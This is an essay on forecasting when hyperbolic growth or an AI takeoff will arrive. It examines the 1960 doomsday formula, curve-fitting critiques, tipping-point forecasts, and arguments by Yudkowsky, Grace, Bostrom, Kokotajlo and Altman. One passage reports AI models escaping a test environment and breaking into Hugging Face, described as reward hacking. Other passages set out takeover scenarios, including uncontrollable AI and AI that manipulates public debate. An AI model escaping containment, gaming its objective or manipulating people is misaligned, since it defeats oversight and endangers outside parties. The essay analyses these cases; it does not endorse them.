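The best-known date of this kind has just passed. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal Science. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

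Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at protecting its members from the environment. They therefore let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the formula to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit gave *e* ≈ 1.01 and a critical time of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

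The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained this in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), and added that an error range of five and a half years could never justify naming a single day. *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (Time, 1960) had already reported that von Foerster didn't believe the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted governments to take population control seriously, and proposed holding families to just over two children.

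The formula's inventors offered evidence that it could forecast. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population evidence of his day, could have predicted the critical date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought the error had fallen to about ten years by 1960. But the calculation showed only that earlier fits would have approached the 1960 fit. It couldn't show that the forecast was accurate, because nobody had yet seen what would happen in 2026.

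The table compares the formula with the actual population. The formula's values are for the middle of each year, except in the last row. The actual figures up to 1999 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), the figure for 2023 from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025), and the last from *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (Interia, 2026).

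| Year | Population by the 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6 |
| 2023 | 54 | 8.06 |
| 1 October 2026 | more than 1,400 | about 8.3 |

For about thirty years the real population was ahead of the formula. Umpleby's list of writings on the equation includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn wrote that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The formula did fail, but showing this took longer than he expected.

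The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead of the formula's prediction in 1994. The two accounts nearly agree, because the actual and predicted populations cross at about that time, and a small difference between population estimates can move the crossing by a year or two. After that, the formula's predictions quickly rose far above the actual population. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula had the population doubling every five years by 2016, and eventually in less time than a pregnancy takes.

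### Why the formula failed, and when it showed

The total population is a poor guide to when the formula stopped being true. Under the formula, the growth rate keeps rising, from about 1.7% a year in 1970 to 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1970 according to Johansen and Sornette, or at about 2.3% in 1963 according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), and on either account it was falling by the early 1970s. But the population was then larger than the formula predicted, and the predicted total took another twenty years or so to catch up. During those years, a check against the total population would have made the forecast look good.

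Economists later described a clearer mechanism for the loop, which also helps explain the failure. In a model by Michael Kremer, which Sandberg sets out, more people produce more ideas, so technology improves faster when the population is larger. Better technology feeds more people, and the population grows until output per person is back at subsistence level. Together, these assumptions make the yearly increase in population proportional to the square of the population, almost exactly the rule von Foerster and his colleagues found.

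The subsistence assumption was the one that failed, because families whose incomes rose well above subsistence stopped having as many children as they could feed. In Gibbs' article, Cohen says von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

People who expect an AI takeoff reasonably reply that AI could restart the old loop, which broke because people stopped turning extra output into extra people. If AI systems could do research, a company could add researchers by spending extra income on computers. Sandberg similarly says that growth would probably become extremely rapid if minds could be copied. This is a good reason to think that hyperbolic growth could return, but it doesn't justify a date calculated from population records.

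### One set of data, many dates

Later researchers kept the same curve but moved its date. *Hominid evolution* (2010) put the critical time at about 2040 and described the lack of any clear departure from the formula as "rather alarming". Its curve gives 6.0 billion people for 2000, which is about right, but 14 billion for 2023. The original formula already gave about 11 billion for 2010, far above the real figure, so the departure was hard to see only because researchers had moved the date.

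Yakovenko checks for such a departure by plotting one divided by the population against time. If growth is hyperbolic, the plot falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the critical time. His data follow such a line fairly closely from about 1800 until 2000, and the line would reach zero in 2030. After 2000 the data bend upwards, away from zero.

Yakovenko fits a slower curve to the population data from 10,000 BCE to 1700, which gives a critical time of 3130. Growth then changed pace, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1700 with perfect population records and the right formula would therefore have been eleven centuries away from the estimate based on later data. This makes the method look much less reliable than the example with Charlemagne and Napoleon does, and an AI takeoff would presumably change the pace of growth again.

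Yakovenko still uses 2030, as the year he expects world population to peak, at 8.23 billion. The United Nations projection that Interia reports peaks at about 10.3 billion in 2084. Interia's figure for October 2026 is already above Yakovenko's maximum. This doesn't refute him yet, because he fitted World Bank figures, which are slightly lower than the UN's, but his forecast leaves little room for further growth.

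Johansen and Sornette tried to calculate a date from such curves. They used world population and output from year 0 to 1998, the Dow Jones share index extended back to 1790, the S&P index from 1871 and several regional share indices from 1920. They concluded that population and the economy shared a critical time of 2052, plus or minus ten years.

Their simpler fits gave later dates of 2078 for population, 2068 for the Dow Jones and 2067 for the S&P. They warn that direct fitting is "highly degenerate", meaning that many different curves match the data almost equally well. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that speed up as the critical time approaches. The ten-year margin already excludes all three of the simpler results, and it is too narrow if the oscillations are noise rather than a real pattern that helps to locate the date.

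The ambiguity arises because a change in the curve's exponent can compensate for a change in its date. When Johansen and Sornette fixed the critical time for population at 2030, 2040 and 2050, the best exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, according to Yakovenko. *End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an interactive version of the 1960 formula, notes that a date of 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. The original values were 2026 and 0.99, so raising the exponent by less than a fifth moves the date more than seventy years later.

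Johansen and Sornette interpret a critical time as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and they think the slowdown in population growth since 1970 may mean the change has already begun, about eighty years early. This makes their forecast hard to test, because either faster or slower growth would support it.

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a joke essay from early 2026, shows the same difficulty in data about AI. It fits hyperbolas to five series: scores on a test of general knowledge, the price of AI output, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour. For four of these, the fit keeps improving as the predicted date moves later, so the result is just the latest date the search allows. Only the count of papers gives a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034, and the essay concludes that it is human excitement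 that is growing hyperbolically.

The essay is a parody. One of its series has only two data points, and its test scores can't exceed 100%. But it has a good way to check a critical time before believing it, which is to see whether earlier and later dates both fit the data worse.

### Output instead of people

World output suits this kind of forecast better than population, since an economy can keep growing while families shrink. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Earlier hyperbolic fits treated every departure from the curve as error. Roodman put random shocks in the growth equation, so a plague or a lucky run of inventions in one century changes where the next century starts.

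Such a model produces a spread of possible futures instead of one curve. Roodman's median date for infinite output was 2047. He took the infinity as a sign that the human economy's growth is unstable over the long run. He also found that recent growth had been slower than his model predicted. Random shocks represent uncertainty better than a single curve does, but they only cover the kinds of surprise that the model allows for. They don't cover a lasting change in the feedback itself, like the one that ended hyperbolic population growth.

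To avoid extrapolating the curve, the economist William Nordhaus asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) what the economy would look like if computing were about to cause explosive growth. Overall growth speeds up only if information technology can replace ordinary labour and capital easily enough for cheap computation to take over a growing share of production. Otherwise, the scarce inputs limit growth, however cheap computation becomes.

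Nordhaus therefore looked for several signs, including faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of information technology within capital. Most of his tests came out negative. A few indicators were moving in the right direction, but so slowly that he thought they would take about a century to reach the levels his theory requires. His data come from before the present wave of AI, so they provide little evidence about the 2020s, but anyone can run the same tests again on new data.

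### A test case from climate science

Climate scientists have had a similar argument about the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Many think it could collapse if the climate passes a certain threshold. Near such a threshold, a system should recover more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow larger and last longer. In principle, researchers can measure these changes and extrapolate to the year when the system will reach the threshold.

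In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Direct measurements cover only a couple of decades, so they used sea-surface temperatures in the northern Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute.

In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2024) objected that the calculation assumes a particular kind of threshold and a steady approach to it, that one temperature series may not represent the whole circulation, and that researchers have filled gaps in old records in different ways. When they applied the same method to other data sets and other substitutes for the circulation, they got dates from 2050 to 8065.

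The 95% range in the first paper correctly describes the uncertainty that remains if the model and the data are right, but most of the uncertainty turned out to be about whether they are right. The same is true of the margin of five and a half years in the 1960 forecast and the margin of ten years in Johansen and Sornette's. Ben-Yami and colleagues don't claim that the circulation is safe. A system can be losing stability, and that can be worth worrying about, even when nobody can calculate the year it will collapse.

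AI forecasters can often measure what they care about more directly than the climate scientists can. But they are at a disadvantage because companies change their methods, budgets and goals from one year to the next, whereas ocean physics will be the same in 2050.

### Dated forecasts for AI

Most people who now publish dates for AI combine trends with judgment. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In it, AI systems match the best human programmers in 2027 and then speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within about a year.

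By the end of 2025 the group had built a new model, which put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had. In the spring of 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. Forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but the three-year shift was large for an event that was supposed to be two years away. It came mainly from a change in the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of the programming. This is the same sort of quantity as *e* in the formula above, and changing it moves the date in the same way.

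To get from the programming date to a date for superintelligence, a forecaster also has to estimate how quickly research accelerates once programming no longer needs people. That depends on the feedback strength of AI research.

Forecast dates depend heavily on which event is being forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, one question is about when a "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a system must pass tests that include holding a conversation well enough to pass for human, solving school mathematics and playing an old video game. Another question is about a stricter kind of general AI, which must also assemble a complicated model car from instructions. Forecasters on the site have consistently expected the second several years after the first. Neither question covers AI research, so both forecasts could be correct even if a company automated its research before either date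 or long after the first.

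## The view that a decisive moment would pass unrecognised

People can fail to forecast an event and still recognise it when it comes, as they do with earthquakes. Several writers think a takeoff would be different, and that its most important moment could pass while people were still arguing about whether anything unusual was happening. None of them makes the whole argument. Put together from their separate claims, it runs roughly as follows:

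1. The step that sets off the takeoff may look like routine work, and may surprise even the researchers who take it (Vinge).
2. The timing depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else knows less (Yudkowsky).
3. Every sign that AGI is near will have some other plausible explanation until AGI is actually running (Yudkowsky).
4. People hesitate to act on a disputed sign because they fear looking foolish, and they mistake this fear for uncertainty about the facts (Yudkowsky).
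5. People are poor judges of machines far below human level, so steady progress will look like a sudden jump (Yudkowsky, in Sandberg's formal version).
6. Nothing need feel different at the moment when turning back becomes impossible (Bostrom).
7. The chance to change the outcome may disappear before AI visibly transforms the economy or takes power (Kokotajlo).

### A surprise to the researchers

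In his 1993 paper, Vinge writes that the triggering event will "likely be unexpected", perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagines them protesting that all their earlier models had been catatonic and that they were only tweaking some parameters. A month or two later, or perhaps a day or two, humanity would be in what he calls the Post-Human era.

This is weaker than saying that the moment would pass unrecognised. The researchers in Vinge's joke are surprised, which means they noticed what happened. Vinge also expects years of visible symptoms beforehand, such as automation taking over increasingly higher-level jobs and radical ideas spreading faster. He thought new ideas took decades to reach the wider culture in the 1960s, but only about eighteen months by 1993. So people could see the singularity coming and still be surprised by when it arrived.

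A trigger could be harder to notice than the one Vinge imagines. Suppose AI does all of a company's research and halves the cost of running its models in four months. Each further halving takes 1% longer than the last, so progress gradually slows. If a small change in method instead made each halving take 1% less time than the last, the loop would gain a critical time. But the sixth halving would come after 23.4 months instead of 24.6, and nobody would notice anything on the day of the change.

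That explosion would also take 33 years to reach its critical time. In the much faster series that Chan and colleagues describe, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and staff who tracked their own progress would probably notice the speedup within a year. So if the ratio stays fixed, only a slow explosion can have a trigger that is easy to miss. But the ratio might drift from 99% down to 76% over several years, which would make the beginning hard to see even though the end would still be fast.

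### Why the signs stay open to dispute

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) mostly concerns people outside the leading project. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew in 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky also believes Fermi said in 1940 that nuclear power, if possible at all, was fifty years off, but admits he didn't keep the citation.

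He argues that if the inventors couldn't see it coming, people who knew less had little chance. Some respected thinkers still called heavier-than-air flight impossible four years after the Wrights flew, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

Yudkowsky thinks that people who say "fifty years" often mean "I don't see how to do it", and that they can still not see how until very near the end. A reader's comment under the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the successful one, the expected wait is twenty rolls, so a correct forecast never gets shorter. AI research would resemble this if it depended on a few insights that arrive at random. If it depended mainly on growth in computing power, forecasters could track how much more growth was needed, as those who calculate dates from trends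 hope to do.

He also doubts that confident forecasts of a distant AGI come from any real model of progress. At a conference where most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively, one predicting that AI would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, a test of whether a machine can tell what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new result of about 70% made that prediction look less safe, though it had not yet failed.

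Yudkowsky's other evidence is a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave 44 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the researchers had no basis for their estimates. Readers of the essay pointed out that the first group had just estimated when several particular jobs would be automated, and may have given a later final date to stay consistent. That would explain part of the gap, though it doesn't make either number more trustworthy.

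The Wright and Fermi cases raise a worry about selection, because people remember those forecasts for being so wrong. To find out how reliable a forecast of "fifty years" is, someone would have to choose a list of technologies without looking at the forecasts, then count how often fifty years was about right and how often the technology never came. Yudkowsky grants that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was, and claims only that being right and being wrong feel the same from the inside. Without such a count, his cases show that experts can miss a breakthrough two or three years away, but not how often they do.

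Fermi's case is also mixed evidence. His 90% left a one-in-ten chance of a chain reaction, and other physicists acted on that possibility. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who was working on the same problem, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that a chain reaction was likely soon.

The two cases also concern forecasting more than recognition. The Wrights knew that they had flown, and Fermi knew that his reactor worked. The government kept the reactor secret from the public for more than two and a half years. That secrecy supports the second premise, about outsiders, but not the first.

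Yudkowsky thinks there may well be evidence, which he compares to smoke coming from under a door, but that people will always be able to argue about what it means. One reason is that the first impressive task a machine masters will tend to be one whose difficulty people had overestimated. Some people once thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. But Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything else, so the main lesson was that chess was easier than it had seemed. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, used more general methods, and Yudkowsky took it more seriously, but anyone could still reply that Go had turned out to be easy too.

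Yudkowsky also examines what leading scientists had said would convince them that AGI was near. Some were waiting until they could see how to build it with existing tools, but by then the problem would be almost solved. They also mentioned their own work no longer feeling difficult, but companies pay researchers to work on whatever is still difficult. A third sign was an AI that seemed intelligent in conversation, which he thinks would already be an AGI.

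Machines can now hold a good conversation, at least for many users, and the argument about AGI has continued. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that the signs would be disputed, but it counts against his guess that good conversation would come only with AGI. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists other feats once proposed as signs of imminent AGI, including playing Go, creating art and driving cars. AI has achieved them all, and most people did not conclude that AGI was about to arrive.

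A more recent example is from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI singularity explained*, Shivam reports that the author James Barrat took this as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called it reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to raise its score. He pointed out that the models had never abandoned the objective they were given. Two professors at the University of Sydney, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, blamed a "gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI. These commentators mostly did not dispute the facts of the break-in.

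People can disagree in this way even when the evidence is strong. Suppose one person thinks there is a 1% probability that a takeoff has begun, and another thinks there is a 30% probability. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if a takeoff has begun as if it hasn't. They should move to about 9% and 81%. Both have learned a lot, but they still disagree about whether a takeoff is under way. If both think a 5% probability justifies precautions, though, they can now agree to take them.

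### Whether people need permission to act

Yudkowsky's title comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Among students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees only calm people.

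Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He expects no equivalent for AGI. To check whether your doubts are about timing, he suggests imagining that everyone on Earth gave AGI the same probability that you do and agreed that a certain policy was the right response. If you would find the policy much easier to support in that case, your hesitation was mostly about how others would react.

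Katja Grace (2021), who led the survey of AI researchers, agrees with about half of the essay, but not with its account of alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was ringing too, and the people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and readily followed a person in a vest. These few films show that an alarm doesn't reliably get a group to act, but not how often people ignore one.

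Grace thinks real alarms work in several ways. They wake people, they make an unbearable noise, and in places like schools and dormitories people leave because an authority requires it. An alarm also gives nervous people a reason for leaving other than their own judgment. Most of these effects come in degrees, and none of them requires everybody to change their view at the same moment.

Without an alarm, she says, concern usually grows in small steps. One person asks whether anyone can smell something, another says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. *Beyond fire alarms* applies this to larger dangers. Climate change, the ozone hole and genetic engineering all led to a great deal of caution, apparently without a single moment when worrying became acceptable. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence of ozone depletion, and several countries then banned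 the chemicals responsible. But smaller groups of scientists were already worried, and their work presumably prompted the report.

Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people slower to react than they should be. But she expects evidence and concern to keep building, whereas Yudkowsky expects people to remain about as uncertain as they are now until very near the end. Her examples show that societies can act on disputed evidence, but they are less reassuring about speed. The Montreal Protocol, the main treaty protecting the ozone layer, came eleven years after the 1976 report, whereas an intelligence explosion like the one Chan and colleagues describe would speed up research tenfold in about 17 months. Grace herself says that the usual process doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

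The response to the events of 2026 seems to fit her account better than his. Shivam reports that more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies signed a statement asking governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, in case automated research begins to move faster than the institutions that track it. They signed it while experts were still arguing about what the Hugging Face break-in meant.

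Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, explained inaction as a coordination failure, in which companies might agree that someone should stop but none will stop alone. Vinge had argued in 1993 that AI progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, because the advantages of being ahead were so great. If competition is the main obstacle, companies might carry on even after a warning that every laboratory recognised. Fear of looking foolish probably explains the silence in 2017 better than it explains the failure to slow down in 2026.

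### How steady progress can look like a jump

Sandberg took the idea behind his linear takeover from Yudkowsky and turned it into a formula. He suggests that if machine intelligence at time *t* is *a* + *bt*, where *a* is the starting level and *b* is the yearly gain, then perceived intelligence grows as *e*^(*a*+*bt*).

In a small example, machine intelligence starts at 0 and gains 0.1 units a year, and human intelligence is 10 units. The last column shows machines' apparent intelligence as a percentage of the intelligence people perceive in another person.

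| Year | Machine intelligence | Apparent intelligence (human = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 80 | 8 | 14% |
| 90 | 9 | 37% |
| 100 | 10 | 100% |
| 110 | 11 | 272% |

By year 50 machines are halfway to human level but still seem to have achieved almost nothing. Half of the apparent rise to human level happens in the last seven years.

The model explains why people might notice late, but it doesn't imply that they would never notice. The crossing would be hard to miss, since machines would seem to improve more in the ten years after it than in the century before. The illusion also depends on people relying on their impressions. A researcher who gave every machine the same test, on a scale that measured ability evenly, would see a straight line from the first year. But nobody has such a scale for general intelligence, so researchers use many narrow tests, each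 covering only part of the range.

Sandberg adds in parentheses that a machine's ability to affect the world might follow the same exponential curve, in which case the jump would be real. Test scores would rise steadily for decades while the economic effects stayed tiny, and then they would grow enormously within a few years. Someone who watched only the economy would get very little warning.

A single scale also hides how uneven machines' abilities can be. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagines that human-level AI requires three abilities, and that machines acquire them one at a time. By the time the last ability reaches human level, the other two are far beyond it, so the first complete system is superhuman from the start. Bostrom's description of current AI fits this scenario fairly well. He compared using it to working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it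 is "always their first day at the job", because the systems can't keep learning from experience (remarks to Business Insider, reported by The Week). If continual learning is the main thing missing, a company that solved it might have a system well above human level almost at once.

### What an event horizon can and can't show

Bostrom made those remarks in July 2026, when journalists asked researchers whether the singularity had arrived. He also compared the situation to falling into a black hole. A traveller who crosses the event horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet "everything still seems the same as before".

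The physics of black holes supports part of this view. An event horizon is the boundary of the region from which light will never reach the distant universe. Its location therefore depends on the whole future, and no measurement made in one place at one time can find it.

In an extreme case, a spacecraft sits at the centre of an enormous hollow shell of matter that is collapsing inward. The shell exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it, so the crew's instruments detect only empty space. If the shell goes on to form a black hole, the crew will be inside an event horizon some time before the shell reaches them, and from then on not even a light signal can get out. But if something halts the collapse soon enough, there was never a horizon there. At the time, the crew's instruments would show the same readings in both cases.

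Something similar could be true of AI. Suppose a company builds a system it can't control, and rivals will build their own within two years. Whether that was the point of no return depends partly on whether someone finds a way to control such systems before then, so nobody could know on the first day, however carefully they examined the system.

But a horizon that can't be detected locally can still be located. Astronomers can work out the mass of a black hole from the orbits of nearby stars, and the mass gives the size of the horizon. The black hole at the centre of our galaxy has a mass of about four million suns, so its horizon is roughly 12 million kilometres from its centre. A traveller would feel nothing at the crossing but could calculate beforehand when it would happen, and the estimate would be good unless a lot more matter fell in later. No one has an equally good theory of AI takeoffs,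 but that gap in present knowledge doesn't show that their timing is impossible to know.

Unlike the traveller, AI researchers also have a series of changes to study. In free fall, one minute in a closed cabin is much like the next, but researchers can give the same tests to one model after another and compare how long each improvement took. This could show that progress was accelerating, though perhaps only after a delay, but it couldn't show whether people were still able to turn back.

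The traveller wouldn't stay unaware for long, either. Anyone who fell into that black hole would reach the centre within about a minute of crossing the horizon, and would unmistakably feel gravity stretching them before then. We can't tell from Bostrom's comparison how long the equivalent interval would be for AI.

Bostrom himself thinks we can tell something about where we are. He sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, since today's systems lack continual learning. If a runaway can't start without continual learning, this fits his black hole comparison, because a traveller far from any black hole can be confident of not having crossed a horizon. But his reasoning is less convincing if the decisive moment is when people lose control of the outcome, because they might lose it to much less capable systems.

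### Too late before anything visible happens

Kokotajlo, whose group wrote *AI 2027*, argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people who want to reduce the risks of AI should plan around the "point of no return", the day they lose the ability to reduce those risks significantly. That day could come years before an AI takes control of anything.

He gives three examples. In one, a superhuman AI is still safely confined, but nobody knows how to make such a system pursue the right goals, and there is no time to persuade other developers not to release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that slowing them down becomes politically impossible. In the third, AI is unremarkable except at persuasion, but has damaged public debate so badly that governments and companies can no longer take the risks seriously.

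None of these situations requires unusually fast economic growth, so Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* warns against using growth to measure how close we are. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. New industries need factories, permits and customers, which can take years, while a campaign that wins over a legislature might take months.

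Under Kokotajlo's definition, the decisive moment is very hard to observe because it depends on what people could have done. Even a historian with complete records would have to judge whether a treaty or a research programme would have worked if someone had started it a month earlier. The moment also differs between groups, since a small research group might lose all its influence years before a government with the power to close data centres does.

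People can also agree on the facts and still disagree about whether such a point has passed. The scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in The Week, says that we can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that mainly greed stops us. In Kokotajlo's second example, people could still turn the machines off, but too many people profit from leaving them on. Marcus would say that we are still in control, since nothing physically prevents us from acting. Kokotajlo could reply that an option nobody will ever take does nothing to reduce risk. The disagreement is about how likely people are to change their minds, which is hard to predict, though polls, votes and laws give some evidence.

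Kokotajlo accepts that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years rather than in one day, and that this may have begun years ago. If so, there would be no single decisive moment to identify, even if people noticed that they were losing influence.

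## The view that it has begun and has no single moment

Within six months of his six-word story, Altman had stopped saying it was unclear which side of the singularity we were on. In June 2025, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

This doesn't contradict what he said in January, because people can know that something has started without knowing when, as a passenger who wakes up on a moving train knows that it has left the station. But Altman goes further in the essay and suggests that the singularity has no single starting moment. He writes that it "happens bit by bit" and that technological progress is "one smooth curve". An event horizon is a poor image for this, since it is an exact boundary that anyone past it must have crossed at a particular time.

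His evidence that the takeoff has started is mostly about how useful AI has become. Hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT, AI agents began to do real cognitive work in 2025, and scientists say they are two or three times as productive as before. He thinks people miss how strange this is because they adapt so fast. For example, once AI can write a beautiful paragraph, they start asking when it will write a beautiful novel.

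The claim about scientists is the weakest of these. Robin Hanson asked why their wages hadn't doubled or tripled too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the exchange in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, had an AI model list reasons pay might lag by years, such as fixed contracts and employers keeping much of the gain. So the lack of a matching rise in pay doesn't refute Altman, but his claim still rests on what scientists say about themselves, not on a measurement of their output.

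### Three loops and a smooth curve

Altman expects progress to keep accelerating because of three feedback loops. The first is in research, where today's AI tools help people find better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware, which lead to better tools. He calls this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and says it isn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code without human help. The second is financial. AI creates economic value, which attracts investment in data centres, which run more AI. The third is still hypothetical. Once people had built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots could mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

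As with software and chips, these loops would run at very different speeds. The financial loop can also run backwards, because investors will pay for fewer data centres if AI earns less than they hoped.

Much of the change Altman describes is fast, although Fortune (2025) put him in the slow, "or at least, slowish", takeoff camp because of the essay's title. He imagines a decade of research taking a year or even a month, and suggests that people might solve high-energy physics one year and begin colonising space the next. He expects this to be gentle to live through, and thinks it will feel "impressive but manageable". Even if the change is continuous, it could be too fast for a legislature to respond to.

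The loops also fit badly with the smooth curve. Altman calls the curve exponential, which means a constant growth rate. Yet he says the rate of progress will "obviously be quite different" if AI can do a decade of research in a year, or if robots can run the whole supply chain. If he is right, the growth rate will change at those points, and a historian could date them at least roughly.

He used stronger words a year later. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the Relentless podcast in July 2026, adding, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) quotes him as calling it the moment he and his colleagues "used to talk about at the lunch table". He probably means the present period by "moment", since otherwise he would be contradicting his own essay.

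Few people seem to have expected OpenAI to make the more testable claim that it had achieved AGI. In July 2026, IBTimes UK reported that traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave an 11% chance that the company would announce AGI by the end of the year.

### Why an exponential always seems to be taking off

Altman writes that the curve of progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". This is exactly true of an exponential. Let the quantity at time *t* be *x*(*t*) = *x*₀·e^(*kt*), where *x*₀ is its starting size and *k* its growth rate. Then *x*(*t* + *s*) = e^(*ks*)·*x*(*t*), so the curve seen *s* years later is the same curve multiplied by a constant. If two observers *s* years apart each label their own present as 1, their charts are identical.

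For example, suppose a quantity doubles every year. In any year, it was at about 3% of its present level five years earlier and will be at 32 times that level five years later. An observer will always feel that almost nothing happened until recently and that something enormous is about to happen. Slower exponential growth has the same shape over a longer period. Princeton CITP gives the example of a bank account that takes about 70 years to double, whose growth would look just as dramatic on a chart covering enough centuries.

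In *singularity is near*, amitp (2005) argues that exponential curves have no "knee" where they turn sharply upwards, though people often say that we have reached one. The apparent knee, amitp adds, always lies near the right-hand edge of the chart. On a square chart that covers the last *T* years and is just tall enough for the latest value, the slope on the page at *u* years before the end is *kT*·e^(−*ku*), where *k* is the exponential growth rate. The curve reaches 45 degrees, a reasonable place to see a knee, when *u* = ln(*kT*)/*k*.

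If the quantity doubles every year, a 20-year chart has its knee 3.8 years before the end, and a 100-year chart has it 6.1 years before the end. The formula doesn't include the calendar date. A 20-year chart that ends at the start of 1990 has its knee in 1986, and one that ends at the start of 2026 has it in 2022. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so someone looking at the chart ending in 2026 could easily believe the knee marks the start of the takeoff.

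The technology writer Kevin Kelly concluded in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if the singularity is the place where an exponential seems to shoot upwards, it has been near throughout history. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, similarly says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that it is "a very bad idea" to treat the feeling of being at a critical point as evidence, because people would have that feeling anywhere on the curve.

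Seth and Altman describe the curve in almost the same words, but Altman wants to reassure his readers and Seth wants to warn his. When Altman remarked that life so close to superintelligence was "much less weird than it seems like it should be", Mowshowitz objected that this is just "how exponentials work". If growth always looks flat behind us and steep ahead, we can't infer a gentle future from a calm past, or a crisis from how steep the future looks.

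Seth also thinks we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. This doesn't follow from the shape of an exponential, because the curve has no special point, even in hindsight. Historians could date the singularity only if something else happened, such as the growth rate changing or the curve crossing a level that mattered.

### Growth that does mark a date

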